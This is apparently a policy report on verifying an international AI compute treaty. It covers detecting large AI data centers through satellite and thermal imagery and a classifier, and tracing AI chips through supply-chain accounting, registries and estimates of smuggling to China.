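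Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, a row of backup generators along the building, and a nearby substation. Each on its own could have another explanation. A substation may serve the factory next door, and many large buildings have cooling equipment. A warehouse can be as large as a data hall and have the same pale, flat roof, but it has loading bays and trucks around its edges instead of generators and chillers.

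These features vary between countries and companies. Substations in China are often inside a building with only the cables showing, and hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put them indoors. Amazon uses unusual cooling, and so does Galaxy, a campus at Ulanqab planned for up to 800 MW. Tan and colleagues visited Galaxy and describe a cooling design without central chillers. An analyst trained on American sites could misidentify such sites.

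The Federation doubts that analysts can find large data centers from scratch in optical images, because the buildings may be too generic. Epoch AI found one in Mississippi, but its researchers already knew the county and the owner.

Images work better for checking an address. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used detailed aerial images to check whether each address from existing lists fell on a building that could reasonably be a large data center. Standardized designs made this easier, but an address sometimes belonged to another building on the campus, and some images were out of date. Companies were building so quickly that some sites might not have appeared in any available image or map. The newest sites are therefore the most likely to be missing, and they tend to have the newest chips.

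### Thermal images

An optical image can show that a building has chillers, while a thermal image can show whether they are giving off heat. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026. Its resolution of 3.5 metres is unusually high for a thermal satellite but too coarse to count the fans on a chiller. The Federation expects HotSat-2 could detect heat from roofs, cooling equipment and substations.

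SatVu (2025) demonstrated the method with a thermal image of a bitcoin mining company's main site in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest data centers in the country. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* that the image shows heat across the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. This is good evidence that thermal images can show a large site in operation. However, someone searching for AI clusters by their heat would also find the Rockdale mine and many factories.

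SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat often reveals the start of operations days or weeks before an announcement. That is plausible, since running equipment gives off heat whether or not the owner has announced it. The company also advertises monitoring "24/7, regardless of weather", which is harder to believe. A thermal camera works at night, but thick cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light, and a single satellite passes over a given site only at intervals.

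Drones can fly closer and below the clouds, but only where the law allows it and someone already knows the site's address. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight on 9 March over a planned 300 MW data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Press reports had said the site would be online in late 2025, and SynMax, which sells such surveys, suspected it was late. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* used thermal drone footage of the same site to show that it was running on dozens of gas generators that had no permit. The site had more than 60 of them. Its permits would have been a poor guide to its power use, and an ordinary photograph could not have shown which generators were on.

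### Confirming a site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much an analyst can confirm about a site without visiting it. The site is close in size to the 100,000-chip cluster, and Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of it by late August 2026. At the Federation's prices of hundreds to several thousand dollars per image, all seven would cost between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars.

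Coloured smudges on the fans of the cooling towers were one sign of operation. A satellite camera records the colours a fraction of a second apart, so only a spinning fan looks smudged. Epoch AI used these smudges to judge that the first building was running in June 2025. In March 2026 it saw water vapour above that building's towers. Another building had towers by then but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI did not count that building as running at full capacity until May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

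Epoch AI also used local records. In September 2026, the local government announced that a third building had passed a stage in its completion paperwork. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers and estimated that the building would open in late December.

Running fans show that a building is producing heat, but not what is producing it. Epoch AI distinguishes the AI buildings at Horinger partly by their cooling. Two of the campus's three zones have enough cooling for AI chips, while the third does not and is probably an ordinary data center. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, add that Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Without those documents, the case for AI would rest on the density of the cooling, and a crypto mine can have cooling just as dense.

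An inspector who can place sensors near a building can also check it for vibration from compressors and fans, noise, and electromagnetic emissions from the computers. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these signals as ways to confirm a suspicion, because the sensors are useless until someone knows where to put them.

### Clymer's classifier

A computer could in principle search images of a whole country for buildings that look like data centers. The Federation calls this "primarily conceptual at present" because it would need many training images and an accurate way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. But Joshua Clymer had already built a small version in 2025, a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in the sample above 10 MW, which they equate to about 10,000 H100e. It missed all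 four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW and included a small university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites above 10 MW, and the result is hard to interpret without it. If the classifier found ten out of ten, it could still miss a quarter of all such sites, because a classifier with that miss rate would find all ten about one time in twenty. Finding 30 out of 30 would be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%, and it would take about 300 out of 300 to lower that limit to 1%. Verifying a treaty would require a miss rate closer to 1%, because a classifier that missed 10% of such sites would have a 65% chance of missing at least one if a country had ten undeclared sites.

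The four misses are even weaker evidence, because a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range, or higher if the sample had few sites just above 10 MW. A test like this can only use known sites, which are probably easier to recognize than the rest.

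Koopmanschap and Barten say that one study is enough to show that detection at 10 MW is possible, but not to establish the smallest detectable site. They do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, and a search of a whole country depends heavily on that error rate.

### Why smaller sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten give another reason to expect detection to fail below about 10 MW, which does not depend on Clymer's sample. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. The table combines their cooling figures with Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim's estimates of the number of data centers in the world in 2023.

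| Site | Power | Typical cooling | Buildings with similar equipment | Data centers of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, and 3% of smaller ones | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers | Between the figures above and below |
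| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100e can fit in about 2,000 square metres, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an array of cooling towers beside such a small building is an anomaly. A cooling tower on a small building is not rare enough to identify a data center, because the United States has millions of commercial buildings and 3% of them, at least tens of thousands, have cooling towers. A row of towers big enough to remove 10 MW of heat is much rarer, so an analyst has to measure the equipment as well as notice it.

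A site with 1,000 H100e needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices also have on their roofs. A site with 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and releases its heat through outdoor units much like a shop's. Aircraft and drones can take far sharper pictures than satellites, but these do not help identify a site whose cooling equipment looks like that of other buildings.

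Electricity records also become less useful as the load shrinks. A steady 1 MW load could be a large hospital or a telephone exchange, and 100 kW is typical of millions of American businesses that run refrigerators or stay open all night. Pilz and Heim's counts are also probably too low, because they lacked data on many company-owned data centers and on China.

The boundary at 10 MW is less sharp than the table suggests. Some very large sites also use air-cooled chillers. A 10 MW site would need only six chillers like those at Colossus 2, which would not look unusual behind a hospital. The number of H100e that 10 MW can support also depends on the chip. Including servers and networking, 10 MW of IT power is enough for about 7,000 H100s, or for Rubins equivalent to about 24,000 H100s.

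This is reassuring for a cluster of 100,000 H100e, as long as nobody disguises it. The cluster would need 14 times as much power as Clymer's boundary if it used H100s. If it used Rubins, it would still need four times as much, and about 25 chillers of the kind at Colossus 2. The main doubt is whether a classifier trained on data centers from 2025 would recognize a cluster housed in a yard of containers.

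### False alarms

Suppose a monitor runs a classifier over a country with 200,000 large industrial and commercial buildings, of which 1,000 are data centers. The monitor already has 900 of the data centers on a list. Of the remaining 100, 10 are undeclared AI sites and 90 are other data centers. The classifier flags every data center, but it also wrongly flags a small share of the other 199,000 buildings. The number of data centers is roughly what Everlyn and colleagues have mapped in China. The other figures are invented, but the conclusions do not depend on their exact values.

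| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Alarms to check after removing listed data centers | Share that are undeclared AI sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,990 | 2,090 | 1 in 209 |
| 0.1% | 199 | 299 | 1 in 30 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 120 | 1 in 12 |

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, more than 99% of its alarms will be false, because ordinary buildings outnumber the targets by about 20,000 to one. Reducing that error rate helps a lot at first. But once it falls to 0.01%, most of the remaining alarms come from ordinary data centers that were not on the list. Getting better at recognizing data centers will not remove these alarms, so the monitor would do better to complete the list.

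A government could afford to check every alarm, though the work would be tedious. If each alarm requires one new $1,000 image and half a day of an analyst's time, the images for 2,090 alarms would cost $2.1 million, and the work would take one analyst nearly five years or ten analysts about six months. With 299 alarms, one analyst could finish in about eight months. A government could not easily send inspectors to 2,090 buildings in another country, so most of the checking has to be done remotely.

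*Global Renewables Watch* (2025) describes a worldwide search of satellite images for wind turbines and commercial solar installations. It mentions the labour needed to filter out false positives, and the researchers trained a second model to do some of this work. Solar panels and turbines should be easier to find than data centers because they look much the same everywhere and stand in the open.

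Electricity records could serve as a second filter. Koopmanschap and Barten describe images and power records as independent, so that using both narrows the list more than either would alone. This holds for many buildings, such as a warehouse that resembles a data center from above but uses far less electricity. But a chemical plant or a crypto mine can have both cooling towers and a steady load. Buildings that pass the image filter are therefore more likely than average to pass the electricity filter, and the combination removes fewer of them than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

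Repeating the search takes less work than doing it the first time. Once analysts have ruled out a building, they need to check it again only if it changes, and free Sentinel-2 images can reveal new construction. They still have to search often, given how quickly xAI converted the factory at Colossus 1. A conversion like that doesn't change the building's outline, so analysts would have to watch for new cooling equipment and substations at existing buildings as well as for cleared land.

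Lowering the power limit quickly makes this search impractical. To look for 1 MW sites, the monitor might have to search five million buildings. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce 50,000 false alarms, and checking them would take more than 100 years of analysts' work and $50 million of images. The classifier might still miss most of the sites, as Clymer's did.

### What the public catalogue covers

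Epoch AI's database is the best public measure of what a search like this can find. When it launched in November 2025, it listed 13 sites, all in the United States. Together they had about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the worldwide total, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the worldwide total is also an estimate.

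The world had about 15 million H100e in late 2025 and has more now. Even at the late-2025 total, the missing 54% would be more than 8 million H100e, enough for 81 clusters of 100,000. Most of it is probably in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody has tried to hide but that Epoch AI has not yet added.

Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 in the database in September. Globaia attributes the low count to what researchers can verify from open sources and warns against reading it as a map of where companies are building. One Chinese site is larger than the 100,000-H100e cluster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts it at 123,000 H100e and 221 MW of IT power. Epoch AI says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, possibly owns and uses the chips, so even at a site this large, the owner can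 be harder to identify than the power capacity. Together with Horinger and Wuhu, the site has about 257,000 H100e, around a sixth of Colossus 2.

Part of the gap comes from Epoch AI's choice to favour large sites and mostly leave out those that began operating before 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. Coverage has also tripled in 13 months, which suggests that the initial figure was low because researchers had spent little time looking.

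Other private researchers have mapped far more facilities. Everlyn and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, describe the company's commercial database, which covers over 1,000 facilities in China with more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, and another 5,000 elsewhere. Its list of Chinese facilities is hundreds of times longer than Epoch AI's was in September, but the database includes ordinary data centers, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

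Unlike either group, intelligence services can point their own satellites at a site repeatedly without paying by the square kilometre, and they can break into a utility's computers to read its records. Low public coverage is therefore weak evidence of how much they know. Nor can outsiders assume that these services have found everything, since they have many other targets and publish almost nothing that could be checked. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that public information gives little basis for estimating the smallest cluster that agencies could find.

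Intercepting internet traffic may help searches for large AI data centers less than one would expect. The data that chips exchange during training stays on the cluster's internal network, where an outside listener can't observe it. External traffic consists of occasional downloads of data and software and uploads of saved models. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this traffic a weak signal at best.

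## Counting chips from factory to owner

Searches for buildings work worst when the site is small or the owner publishes nothing. A monitor can also start from the chips, since each one was made in a factory and somebody paid for it. A monitor who knew how many chips existed and how many were in known locations could calculate how many were unaccounted for without knowing where they were.

### Tracking chips or tracking buildings

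Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that a treaty on AI should rely mainly on tracking chips. They expect that a determined state could hide its data centers, especially if it could train one model across several of them. In their example, a state splits a training run on 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and Clymer's classifier missed every site below 10 MW that it was shown. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each of these sites "if they have the chips to begin with." A monitor who tracks chips well can make it harder for the state to get them unnoticed.

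They also think buildings are the wrong thing to regulate. A treaty could make every country declare its data centers above 5 MW, but most of these would have no AI chips, since ordinary computing used more than 80% of data center power in 2024, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate they cite. Some would run classified government networks, which few states would open to foreigners. Inspectors who did get in would spend their time looking for AI chips, so the treaty might as well cover the chips from the start. This argument is probably weaker now than in 2024, because AI computing capacity has more than doubled every year.

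Their last argument is that the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for AI chips, whereas hundreds or thousands of data centers are big enough to need declaring.

That is a good argument about chips that have not been manufactured yet, but to find the millions already sold, a monitor still needs the owners' records or a search for buildings. A chip count also doesn't show where missing chips are. If the count were 100,000 chips short, the monitor would know at best which country or company to investigate, and would still have to search for a building.

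Each method can also help correct the other. If a data center appears in images but not in anyone's chip records, the records are incomplete, and a gap in the records is a reason to buy more images. Scher and Thiergart recommend using both methods, although they title their appendix "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". They accept that watching data centers may be enough for a government regulating its own companies, but they expect counting chips to be more reliable against a state that wants to cheat. That seems right for future production, but only if the count is accurate enough.

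### The counting points

An AI chip passes through several hands before anyone trains a model on it, and a monitor could count at each stage.

| Stage | Who controls it | What a monitor could count | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, for extreme-ultraviolet machines | Machines delivered to each factory | What the factory prints with them |
| Logic wafers | TSMC, for almost all advanced ones | Wafers started for each customer | How many working chips each wafer yields |
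| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks sold to each customer | Which chip model will use them |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips of each model | Where they go next |
| Server assembly | Many manufacturers | Chips built into each server | The final buyer, if a distributor is involved |
| Sale | Nvidia, Google and a few other designers | Chips and revenue by customer | Later resales |
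| Installation | A few very large owners and many small ones | Chips running at each site | Chips in storage or in transit |
| Retirement | Every owner | Chips scrapped | Whether the owner really destroyed them |

Control is most concentrated at the top of the table and most scattered at the bottom. Packaging is probably the best place to start the count, because that is when TSMC joins the logic chip to its stacks of memory, creating an identifiable object that can be given a serial number. A wafer is not yet evidence of an AI chip, since TSMC uses the same manufacturing processes for other products. After packaging, the chips spread out among assemblers, distributors and buyers in many countries.

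The memory makers could provide a check on TSMC. If a chip model needs eight memory stacks, 100,000 chips need 800,000 stacks, and it would be hard to leave that many out of three suppliers' accounts unnoticed. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of how much of the world's advanced wafers, packaging and memory went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI starts from its own estimate of chip sales and works out the components those chips would have needed, so any error in the number of chips carries through to the component estimates. The results agree with those of several analysts, including JP Morgan and TrendForce, but a monitor who wanted an independent count would still need the production records of TSMC and the memory makers.

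Koopmanschap and Barten want a treaty to restrict the sale of lithography machines so that nobody can secretly set up chip production. They think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too big and too complex. If one ever became feasible, they expect it to be easier to find than the small clusters it would supply. In the worst case, governments could stop all production at the handful of plants involved. China is the main gap in this scheme, since it already makes its own AI chips and foreign monitors have no right to enter the factories.

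A chip that Nvidia has sold may not yet have reached the company that will run it. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server manufacturer. Epoch AI notes that assembly, delivery and installation can then take weeks or months.

Retirement is the least documented stage. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, which is reasonable when most of the stock is recent. For CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI chips, Epoch AI had to assume that about half of the 17,000 chips it owned in 2022 went out of service the following year. An error in that assumption hardly affects an estimate of the world's computing power. But if owners had scrapped 1% of a stock of 20 million chips without telling anyone, 200,000 chips would seem to be missing.

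### The balance equation

A monitor can combine these counts in the way an accountant checks a warehouse:

Expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Unexplained chips = expected stock − chips found

Suppose a country starts the year with 400,000 AI chips and makes none itself. It imports 150,000, exports 20,000 and scraps 10,000, so it should have 520,000 at the end of the year. If inspectors can find only 420,000, 100,000 are unaccounted for. For a company, purchases and resales take the place of imports and exports. For the whole world, imports and exports cancel out.

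Nuclear inspectors apply the same equation to uranium and plutonium and call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, and a difference does not prove theft, because a clerk may have entered a shipment twice or a truck may have been on the road on the day of the count.

A monitor has to count chips in storage and in transit as well as those that are running. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of chips by the end of 2025. If chips take three months on average to go from sale to operation, only about 16 million H100e were running by then. The other 4 million, enough for 40 clusters of 100,000 H100e, were in boxes or half-built server halls, and a monitor who compared only sales with running chips would count them as missing. The delay also changes over time. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave needed about three months to install its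 chips in early 2025 but only about five weeks by the end of the year.

Counting each chip model separately is also better than adding them all up in H100e. If 100,000 H20s went missing, the loss would be only 15,000 H100e, which could easily go unnoticed within the uncertainty about another chip's count.

### Who owns the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten apply a simple form of the equation to the whole world. They write that researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some known and some not.

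These numbers come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database of who owns the world's AI computing power, and are in H100e rather than chips. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributed 71% of that computing power to the five "hyperscalers", the large data center operators Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Adding CoreWeave and xAI brings the total to 15.7 million H100e. The Chinese figure also fits only if the unit is H100e. ChinaTalk, mostly using the same data, lists the chips that Chinese customers bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Its entries add up to 3.2 million chips, or 1.16 million H100e.

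| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese customers, official purchases only | 1.12 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | |

Treating H100 equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing capacity, as a count of chips would mislead someone who has to find the physical chips. A production table from Epoch AI shows that manufacturers had shipped 9.2 million chips by September 2024, with a combined capacity of 5.0 million H100e, because many were older or weaker models. A million missing H100e could mean 400,000 B300s or nearly 7 million H20s.

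The database traces chips to owners only by estimation, without following individual chips. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue and prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, then divides them among customers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have published guesses at each company's share. Epoch AI reconciles the two and checks the result against what the companies spent on buildings and equipment. For instance, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13%, because with a constant share, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's rapidly growing investment.

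It also has to allow for discounts. If the hyperscalers buy a fraction *h* of the chips and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, they get more chips per dollar than the average buyer, by a factor of

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at about 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Each of the biggest hyperscalers owns about 2 to 4 million H100e of Nvidia chips. For an owner with 3 million, the difference between 1.03 and 1.06 is nearly 90,000 H100e, so not knowing the exact discount is enough to hide almost a whole cluster.

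Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100e too. That would leave about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They are probably right that most of the 4.5 million has legitimate owners. Epoch AI thinks that dozens of smaller cloud companies own much of it, often as part of projects backed by national governments, and Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e in 2025.

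A million may be too low an upper limit, though. The estimate of smuggled chips that Epoch AI added to the database in April 2026 runs as high as 1.6 million H100e. Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about a million H100e because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. Even a firm limit of one million would leave room for a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e, a size a monitor might be looking for.

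The database also leaves out where the chips are and who uses them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were renting nearly all their chips, so their computing power appears under the names of cloud companies. A newer database of chip imports, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists among its releases for October 2026, covers location. It uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China made itself. The 10% is not directly comparable with the 6% in the table, which covers only official purchases by Chinese companies up to the end of 2025.

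These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e, and the April figures put it at about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026.

### How large a loss would show

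A cluster of 100,000 H100e is 0.5% of the 20.2 million in the ownership data, and would be 0.2% of 52 million. Whether a monitor would notice it missing depends on the error in the balance.

Call the standard error of the unexplained amount σ. If nothing is missing, random errors will push the unexplained amount above 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so a monitor who can live with that many false alarms sets the alarm there. To set off the alarm 95% of the time, a real loss has to be large enough that random errors rarely bring it back below the line. That takes another 1.645σ:

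Smallest loss reliably noticed = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

Nuclear accounting uses the same rule. For a loss of 100,000 chips, σ can be at most about 30,000, which is 0.15% of a stock of 20.2 million and 0.06% of 52 million.

Under the rule, the smallest loss that a monitor would reliably notice is about as large as the full width of the 90% confidence interval, at least when the errors are roughly symmetrical. The interval extends 1.645σ on each side of the estimate, so its width is also about 3.3σ.

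Public estimates are still far from what a treaty would need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Google could lose 1.4 million H100e, or 14 clusters, before the estimate would reliably show it. TPUs are only one type of chip, with one main owner. Adding Nvidia's chips, which are more numerous and have far more buyers, can only make the total less certain.

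A loss of 100,000 chips is much easier to notice when the total is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, with an interval from 507,000 to 534,000. A loss of 100,000 would be nearly a fifth of the company's chips and almost four times the width of the interval. CoreWeave publishes its chip count and power capacity, which is why the interval is so narrow. The interval allows for errors in the model, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave misreports both figures.

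The same is true of most countries. All countries other than the United States and China together host only about 18% of the world's AI computing power. In a country with 300,000 chips, importers' records and a few visits could probably keep the error to 30,000 chips, or 10%.

A monitor should therefore check many small accounts instead of one world total. Suppose the chip counts for 20 countries each have a standard error of 30,000. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard error of about 134,000, and a loss would have to reach about 440,000 chips to show reliably. A loss of 100,000 chips from one country would show in that country's own account. However, a monitor with 100 accounts would get about five false alarms each time it closed them, and a loss of 100,000 chips spread evenly over 20 accounts would be too small to stand out in any of them.

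Chips are much easier to account for than nuclear material. A plant that processes uranium has to weigh and sample powders and liquids, which makes some error unavoidable, whereas chips can be counted one by one. Nvidia presumably knows how many it has shipped, and most of the uncertainty in public estimates comes from outsiders inferring that number from revenue. With the manufacturers' own records, the error from counting production could fall almost to zero. The remaining error would come from shipments in transit, unrecorded scrapping and false reports, and errors from false reports don't follow a bell curve.

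### China

China's chips are the hardest to count. China buys some legally, gets others through smuggling, makes its own and rents more abroad, and nobody has good records of all four. ChinaTalk tried to add them up. The last column of the table assumes that a loss must be about as large as the width of the interval to be noticed reliably.

| Source | Estimate in H100e | 90% interval | Loss that would reliably show |
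|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 175,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 540,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | 1.2 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 3 million |

A cluster of 100,000 H100e could be missing from any of these rows without anyone noticing. The rented chips are outside China, which leaves about 1.8 million H100e in the country. A search for a cluster on Chinese territory only has to account for those.

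Legal imports are the best documented. The sellers are listed companies, and since October 2022 they have sold mostly chips designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls, so nearly all sales of those chips are to China. Nvidia's H20 is by far the most numerous. China bought about 1.5 million before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025, but they add up to only 224,000 H100e. ChinaTalk points out that the H20 has high memory bandwidth and is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. The main uncertainty is in sales of the older A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide.

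This category could grow quickly. The US government has licensed exports of the H200, which has the same rated speed as an H100. Epoch AI found that shipments had not begun by the end of January 2026. About 224,000 H200s would match the rated computing power of all those H20s. Before approving an order, American officials have to judge whether it would take supplies away from American customers, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The licences also leave a record of the buyer and the number of chips, which is useful to a monitor.

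Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of domestic production, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. The next largest makers are Alibaba's T-Head (470,000 chips), Baidu's Kunlunxin (200,000), Cambricon (170,000) and Hygon (160,000). Their chips are much weaker than Huawei's, and T-Head's 470,000 come to only 70,500 H100e.

The Huawei figures are uncertain. Epoch AI lists exactly 100,000 910B chips and 12,500 910C chips for each of the first three quarters of 2024, and it calls its confidence intervals "relatively unprincipled" because it has no revenue figures. Converting the chips into H100 equivalents adds uncertainty. ChinaTalk still trusts its total for domestic chips more than its figures for smuggled or rented chips, because it could take many of the domestic numbers from company reports. Several of the smaller chipmakers plan to go public, and their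 prospectuses should help improve the estimates.

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, estimated the total from demand instead, by working out how much computing power China's uses of AI would need. Business use was the largest part of his estimate for running models. He put it at about 40% of the American level, though companies in both countries disclose little about it. He was also unsure how much computing goes into surveillance and recommendation algorithms, and said he might have missed some uses.

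His result was close to the count of chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts the two at roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e, and they were compared only after both were finished. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the order of magnitude, but with intervals this wide, two estimates can easily be close by luck. They also measure different things, because chips in storage or out of order belong in a count of supply but not in an estimate of use. If the supply count included the chips in a secret training cluster, they would also appear as supply without any known use, and the gap between the two estimates would be a clue. However, the methods would have to be many times more precise before a gap of 100,000 H100e could be distinguished from error.

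A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). The comment doesn't give the number format. If the figure refers to 8-bit operations, it equals about 800,000 H100e, less than half of the estimate for chips in the country. If it refers to 16-bit operations, at which an H100 is half as fast, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, which is close to the estimate. A treaty that asked countries to declare their computing power would first have to specify the unit, including the number format.

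### Chip registries

The obvious way to reduce this guesswork is to keep a registry of the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production. Sastry and colleagues proposed that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to an international registry.

To close the balance equation, a registry would need records for each term. For production, it would list the serial number and model of every chip, preferably as reported by the packaging plant. For sales, imports and exports, it would record the date of each transfer and both parties to it. If seller and buyer report separately, a discrepancy can be traced to particular chips. For retired chips, it would need some proof of destruction. It would also have to track repairs, because technicians in a large cluster replace parts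 all the time, and a registry that listed only servers would soon be wrong about which chips they contain. Finally, it would record each chip's owner, its site and the date when somebody last confirmed that it was there, by a visit or a technical location check.

Serial numbers let a monitor identify missing chips rather than infer a loss from the difference between two large and uncertain totals. If inspectors visit a site that should have 5,000 particular chips and find 400 absent, the monitor knows which 400 to ask about, even if the world total is uncertain.

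The difficulty is counting the chips that already exist when the registry begins. Scher and Thiergart propose that states report these chips and let inspectors check the reports, after which cameras or devices on the chips would monitor them. A state that left 100,000 chips out of its first report would start with a hidden stock. Growth in computing capacity would reduce the problem somewhat. If capacity keeps increasing 2.6-fold a year, chips that predate the registry would make up at most 38% of total capacity after one year and 15% after two.

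An unreported cluster of 100,000 H100s would still have the same computing power a year later, however, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. The old chips would fall further behind the newest clusters but could train better models than before. How much this matters depends on whether a treaty is meant to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability or only from overtaking the leaders.

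A registry of owners would also miss customers who rent chips. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. ChinaTalk wants the US government to require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks do. Five of the eight treaty proposals include some reporting of how owners use their computing power.

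A national registry would be only as trustworthy as the government that kept it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. For chips that TSMC makes, both governments could compare the registry with the records of TSMC, a Taiwanese company. For Huawei's chips, the first entry would come from a factory in China, and only three of the eight proposals would send inspectors into factories.

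## Smuggled and diverted chips

Smuggling to China is the best evidence of how records of where chips are fail in practice, because most of the missing chips passed through companies that kept invoices, serial numbers and customs declarations.

The United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022, using limits on computing speed and on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but almost the same computing speed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the Commerce Department restricted those chips in October 2023. An H800 counts as one H100e, so by that estimate China legally bought enough chips in one year for a cluster of 100,000 H100e. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20. The Commerce Department required a licence for it in April 2025 and lifted the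 restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. By spring 2026, American policy also allowed licensed sales of the H200, though ChinaTalk described the orders as stalled over regulation. The faster Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, was still restricted.

### Epoch AI's two models

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time. Epoch AI built one model from chips that left the legitimate supply chain and another from chips on sale in China's grey market. Smuggled chips pass through both stages, so the two models should give similar totals.

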